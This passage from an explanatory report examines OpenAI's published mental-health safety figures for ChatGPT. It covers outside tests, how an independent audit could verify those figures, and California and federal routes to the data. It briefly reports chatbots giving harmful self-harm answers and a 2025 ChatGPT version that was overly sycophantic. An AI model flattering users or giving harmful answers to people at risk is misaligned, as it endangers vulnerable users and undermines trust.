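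A language model from a company outside the test checked whether each reply contained a referral, and a second model's results matched 98.6% of the time. The user's side of the conversations was less realistic because every user refused in the same words and order.

### Explicit and indirect signs

Mpathic's co-founder Danielle Schlosser told Axios that many systems do fairly well when the risk is very explicit, but almost all of them struggled with subtler signals. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, measured how much difference subtlety makes. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London on scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each scenario, a user asks for help with everyday tasks and gives five hints of trouble, such as poor sleep or withdrawal from friends. The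 user gives either all five hints in message 21 or one in every fifth message.

The researchers ran GPT-5.5 through the API in June and July 2026, with reasoning switched off and no system prompt, for 270 conversations of each kind. Its reply to message 21 met the support workers' standard 59% of the time when the hints came together, but only 3% of the time when the same hints were spread out. Claude Opus 5, the best of the six models, fell from 97% to 87%.

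Despite the 3% result, GPT-5.5 at least suggested getting support in 71% of the spread-out conversations. In eight of the nine scenarios, the support workers wanted more than that, such as a clear instruction to seek help or a pause in the task. Two support workers set the standard, and where they disagreed, the researchers took the more lenient view. The grader was an Anthropic model, which might have favoured Anthropic's chatbots, but it agreed closely with a researcher who scored 80 replies without knowing which kind of conversation they came from.

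None of the hints mentions a plan to die, so the study concerns people outside OpenAI's 0.15%. On suicide itself, Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liu and colleagues gave three chatbots the same statements in different forms. The chatbots intervened appropriately in 88% of cases when one prompt contained all the statements and in 50% when the statements were spread over five turns. The single prompt also told the chatbots to consider every earlier statement, which may explain part of the gap.

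These results suggest that a model's good scores on explicit statements are a poor predictor of how it handles less explicit ones. Peart and colleagues go further, saying that OpenAI's reported gains come from conversations in which users state their distress clearly. OpenAI has not published those conversations, but its tests may well include veiled remarks, since its Model Spec asks for a supportive response to those too.

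### Newer versions against older ones

Several of the tests compared two OpenAI models directly. The table also includes simulations by Wei and colleagues, which Peart and colleagues cite. In these simulations, a user gave signs of suicide risk that only someone familiar with the cultural context would recognise.

| Newer version | Older version | Test | Result for the newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
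| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | CCDH | Harmful answers up from 43% to 53% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Wei and colleagues | Replies that mentioned the hidden risk up from 8% to 42% |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 | Stamatis and colleagues | Harmful answers on self-harm up from 12% to 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | Stamatis and colleagues | Harmful answers on self-harm down from 44% to 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | City University of New York and King's College London | Substantially safer |
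| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nepal and colleagues | About half as many refusals sustained |

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at noticing a hidden danger but possibly worse at withholding harmful information. These are different skills, so a single safety ranking would hide the difference. A model trained to give the fullest safe answer may notice more dangers and also give more information.

The 65% fall comes from comparing the August model with the October model, and no outside test makes that comparison. CCDH's work covers the period before the update. The Guardian tested the October model, and the British role plays may have done so too, but neither has an earlier result for comparison. Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT's mental health support its worst rating on 14 November 2025, but it did not compare the two versions either.

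Except for the GPT-4o and GPT-5 figures, the results for OpenAI's models come from versions released after the October disclosure. These results can show whether ChatGPT has since become safer, and in which situations. However, GPT-5.5's trouble with scattered hints in 2026 is not evidence of how GPT-5 Instant answered an explicit statement of intent in October 2025.

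## What it would take to check OpenAI's figures

Nobody outside OpenAI has repeated any of the measurements it published in October 2025, although outsiders have tested many versions of ChatGPT. All of those figures depend on private material, though some would be much easier to check than others.

### What each figure depends on

| Claim | What a check needs | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
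| How ChatGPT answers today | An account or API access, and prompts | Everything they need |
| 52% fewer undesired answers, as clinicians judged them | The prompts, both models' answers and each clinician's ratings | The percentage and the sample size |
| 91% compliance, against 77% | The test conversations, the automated grader and its policy | The two scores |
| 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages | Private conversations, the definitions and the classifier | The two percentages |
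| 65% fewer undesired answers in live traffic | Private conversations from before and after the changes, and their grades | The percentage |

Anyone can test how ChatGPT answers today, but they usually have to invent the users. MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis* describes researchers who had no access to any company's data, so they had one language model play the users. They based the simulated users on 18 publicly reported cases in which someone's symptoms had worsened while they talked to a chatbot. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, called the work a first step in the absence of better data. Such a simulation can show how a chatbot responds to a certain kind of user, but not how many such users there are.

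The clinicians' result would be the easiest of the October figures to check, because OpenAI presumably still has the answers they graded. A new panel could regrade the 630 answers about suicide and self-harm without access to either model. OpenAI could also release the ratings without the conversations. A list of which model wrote each answer and how each clinician rated it would show each model's failure rate, the number of graders per answer, and whether a few strict graders produced most of the difference between the models.

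Outsiders would need the test itself to check the automated scores. OpenAI says it uses the evaluations it built with its physician network "internally". MentalHealthBench is open, but it is a later, different test and cannot confirm the 91% figure. An outside group with the original conversations and saved answers could check the grading with a different grader. The group would need both the October model and the earlier one to find out whether the October model also does better on new conversations.

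Neither model has been available in ChatGPT since OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 Instant in February 2026. Developers could test any dated copies that remain in the API, but without the app's safeguards. OpenAI could probably run both models itself. It published new scores for the August model in November 2025, when that version was no longer the default.

OpenAI cannot recreate the rest of the product as it was that autumn, with the same router settings, classifiers and users. So an auditor could check the 65% fall only from stored conversations, and users have probably deleted some of those.

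### Steven Adler's call for proof

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and left the company in late 2024, argued in a New York Times essay that OpenAI should prove ChatGPT had become safer. The essay was published on 28 October 2025, the day after the disclosure. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues and would soon allow erotic content for verified adults.

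Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* that Adler wanted OpenAI to "show its work". Adler argued that users should not have to trust the company's claim that it had dealt with its safety problems. He called the new statistics a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had given no rates from earlier months for comparison.

DT Next's *Moral hazard*, an edited version of the essay, includes Adler's proposal for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data regularly. Adler concedes that such reports are imperfect, but thinks they make companies accountable and let the public follow progress. One reason he doubts OpenAI's assurances is that it released an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. OpenAI later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, which Adler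 says can be done with less than $10 of computing power.

His objection is correct for the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published without an earlier rate for comparison. It applies less to the quality of ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI compared the October model with the August model, although it left out the underlying failure rates. Earlier prevalence rates would not have shown whether ChatGPT had become safer, since they do not measure its answers. A quarterly report would need to include both how many people show signs of suicidal planning and how often ChatGPT answers them badly.

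A fixed schedule would also stop a company from publishing only its best results. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier post by Adler, who warned that AI companies tend to share information suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts". Chance alone can produce an apparent improvement. If the true rate stayed at 0.15% all year and OpenAI measured it in a new sample of 100,000 users each quarter, the lowest of the four results would average about 0.137%, which OpenAI could present as an 8% fall.

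Three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies made a similar case in a post for Georgetown Law (2025) on 3 November. They objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or committed to regular updates, and they questioned how independent its clinicians were. They recommended independent audits, which government agencies would ideally carry out and should at least be able to review. They also suspected that OpenAI had brought in the clinicians only to evaluate finished models, but OpenAI says some of them wrote ideal answers, which suggests otherwise.

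Platformer gave OpenAI credit for publishing the data and hoped for an update in six months or a year. OpenAI does not seem to have published a second weekly rate. It does report regularly on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the first half of 2026 on government requests for user data and on child exploitation, including 126,597 reports to an American clearing house, but none on mental health. Counting reports is easier than estimating how many users are in danger, but the page shows that OpenAI can publish figures on a schedule.

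### Reasons for withholding data

Saltz and Leibowicz write that the industry has not agreed on how to protect users' privacy in reports on measurement. Removing names may not be enough, because a conversation about suicide often contains details of a job, a family or a recent death that would identify the person to anyone who knew them. OpenAI could reduce the risk by letting auditors read conversations on its secure systems and publish only totals, but users would still not have agreed to let an outsider read their messages. If the auditors read only conversations from users who had agreed, they would probably miss many of the users with the most to hide.

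Publishing a test can also make it useless. The conversations may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well because they had already seen them. One solution is to publish half of the test and keep the other half private with an outside body. A model that does much better on the published half has probably learned from it. Publishing a classifier's exact instructions could also help people evade it, but its error rates would not.

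OpenAI also had little to gain from publishing its rates. It got headlines about more than a million people in crisis, while companies that published nothing avoided them. The families suing OpenAI could cite the figures as evidence that it knew about the danger. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, legal sensitivity and competition both limit what AI companies share. If only OpenAI met Adler's demand, it would attract more criticism than less open competitors. Requiring the same report from every large chatbot company would remove that disadvantage.

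### An audit of the weekly rate

To audit the 0.15% figure, auditors would first have to settle on a written definition of potential suicidal planning or intent, before seeing any results, so that they could not adjust the definition afterwards. They would then draw a random sample from all accounts active in one week, including teenagers' accounts and conversations in every language.

Assume for now that someone can classify every user correctly. If the rate is *p* and the sample contains *n* users, the 95% sampling interval is approximately:

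p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a rate of 0.15%, a sample of one million users would contain about 1,500 cases, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.142% to 0.158%. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 150 cases, and the interval would run from 0.126% to 0.174%.

The classifier's mistakes are a bigger problem than random variation. To estimate how many cases it misses, clinicians have to read conversations from users it did not flag as well as from users it did.

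Most unflagged users have written nothing relevant, so the auditors should concentrate on those most likely to be missed cases. A second, deliberately oversensitive search could pick out everyone whose messages contain even a faint sign of risk. The clinicians would read a large share of that group and a smaller share of everyone else. The table uses invented numbers to show what such an audit might find.

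| Group | Users in the sample | Users whose chats clinicians read | Real cases they find | Estimated real cases in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,500 | 1,500 | 900 | 900 |
| Found only by the broader search | 20,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 400 (about 280 to 520) |
| Everyone else | 978,500 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 (at most about 290) |

In this example, 600 of the 1,500 flagged users are false alarms, and the classifier misses about 400 real cases, so the best estimate is 1,300 cases, or 0.13% of users. The classifier's recall is about 69% and its specificity about 99.94%. The auditors could use these two values in the correction formula for later weeks without reading everything again.

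The check in the last row is the most expensive because it needs a large sample. Even if clinicians read 10,000 people's chats and found no cases, the true rate in that group could still be as high as about three in 10,000, which would mean about 290 missed cases. If they read only 1,000 people's chats and found none, the rate could be ten times as high, and missed cases could outnumber the 1,300 they had estimated.

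Setting the estimates in the second and third rows both to their lowest values, and then both to their highest, gives a range of about 0.12% to 0.17% for the true rate. That range is more than three times as wide as the sampling interval for a million users. Running the classifier on ten million users would barely narrow the range, because most of the uncertainty comes from how few conversations the clinicians have read.

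The clinicians would also make mistakes. If they wrongly identified one in every 1,000 ordinary users as a case, they would report ten false cases among the 10,000. Scaling up to the whole group would then add almost 1,000 people who were never in danger to the estimate. At least two more clinicians should therefore read any case found outside the flagged group, without knowing the first clinician's verdict.

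At five minutes per user, reading all 13,500 users' conversations once would take about 1,125 hours, or around seven months for one full-time clinician, which OpenAI could afford. Privacy is a more serious objection, because strangers would read a week of chats from more than 12,500 people who had shown no sign of suicidal planning. A language model could do the first reading, but it might miss the same subtle signs as the classifier, so clinicians would still have to check a sample of its results.

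Sample size matters more for the quarterly reports that Adler wants, because the auditors would be comparing two estimates. With a million users sampled each quarter, chance alone would not usually change the estimated rate by more than about 7%, for example from 0.15% to 0.161%. With 100,000 users, the threshold would be about 23%.

OpenAI can improve its classifier and still compare new rates with old ones if it runs both versions on the same week of conversations. If the old version gives 0.15% and the new one gives 0.20%, readers know the difference comes from the method.

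### A blind comparison of the two models

The same audit could test whether the October model answers people at risk better than the August model. For each of the 900 flagged users whom clinicians confirmed as real cases, the auditors would choose one message that shows signs of planning or intent and give both models the conversation up to that point. Clinicians would then grade the two new answers, which no user would see.

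Both models would answer the same messages, so a change in what people write could not explain the result. But the earlier part of each conversation would still contain answers from the model the person had been using, so the auditors should also compare complete stored conversations from before and after the update.

The clinicians should see the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. The auditors can check whether the clinicians recognise a model by its style by asking them to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess right much more often than half the time, the blinding has failed. Clinicians should also count dangerous answers separately.

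Whether 900 messages are enough depends on how often the models fail. If the August model answers 10% of them badly and the October model 3.5%, the August model gives about 90 bad answers and the October model 31 or 32. The reduction is 65%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 76%. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.35%, the models give only nine and three bad answers. The interval runs from about 90% fewer bad answers to about 25% more, so the auditors could not tell whether the model had improved.

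OpenAI wrote in its October post that its models may not behave as intended in these situations "in some rare cases", so the lower rates may be closer to the truth. The auditors would then need about 9,000 confirmed cases, which would mean sampling ten million users at the same rates. They would also need a separate group of cases that the classifier had missed, because the 40 in the example are too few and ChatGPT may fail most often with people whose signs of risk are hard to detect.

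### Legal routes to the evidence

OpenAI could arrange such an audit voluntarily. California law will require some reporting on suicide, but much less than an audit would provide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. From 1 July 2027, companies that operate them must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office will post data from the reports online.

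A count of referrals cannot confirm OpenAI's 0.15% estimate. It does not show how many users received referrals, and a chatbot that recommends a hotline to everyone will have a high count whether or not its users are in danger. The count may also fall because the chatbot has become worse at detecting risk. The first reports will cover 2026, so they cannot be used to check the October 2025 figures.

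The law also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not require them to report the results. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and to submit to regular audits by an independent third party. Neither requirement is in the final text.

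The law may not cover ChatGPT. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. ChatGPT seems to fit this definition, and the exception for productivity tools applies only to bots used solely for the listed purposes. But another analysis for the California Legislature contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products marketed as companions. A letter to legislators from the California State Senate (2025), written the day after the Raines sued, compares Adam's conversations to the ones people have with companion chatbots. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) warns that the line between companions and other chatbots may not always be clear.

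OpenAI seems to expect California's definition of a companion chatbot to include ChatGPT, though its expectation does not settle the question. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, and that legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. This law uses the same definition as the first. OpenAI announced its support in O'Leary's *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026). In a letter to the governor, O'Leary named ChatGPT for Teens among the tools that the law would keep accessible.

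The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) leaves the earlier reporting duty unchanged and adds duties concerning children. From July 2027, companies must assess risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must also undergo independent audits. For chatbots already available, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029, with further audits every two years, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

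According to a summary of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The state's attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential, so the public will get only a high-level summary. The auditors will examine whether a company protects children as the law requires, but they do not have to check the statistics it publishes about users of all ages.

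The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand much more. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion-style chatbots on children and teenagers. It used its power to collect information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC may publish a report on what it learns, but it has to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It could therefore obtain OpenAI's error rates without making them public. OpenAI does not appear to have published any as a result of the inquiry.

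Lawsuits could produce the most detailed evidence. In discovery, the stage before a trial when each side must hand over relevant material, the families suing OpenAI can ask for its taxonomies, thresholds, test results and internal estimates. A judge may limit requests about other users, since the main question in each case is what happened to one person. But the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged their son's messages hundreds of times, so how those systems work and how often they err are relevant to their case.

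When OpenAI described the coordinated California cases in February 2026, the court had not yet assigned them a judge, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Lawyers were still filing new suits that October. Discovery can also be hard on the families. Platformer, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a full list of attendees at Adam's memorial, as well as photographs, videos and eulogies. The families' lawyers may also have to keep what they obtain in discovery confidential unless it comes out at trial. If the parties settle before trial, most of it will probably stay private.
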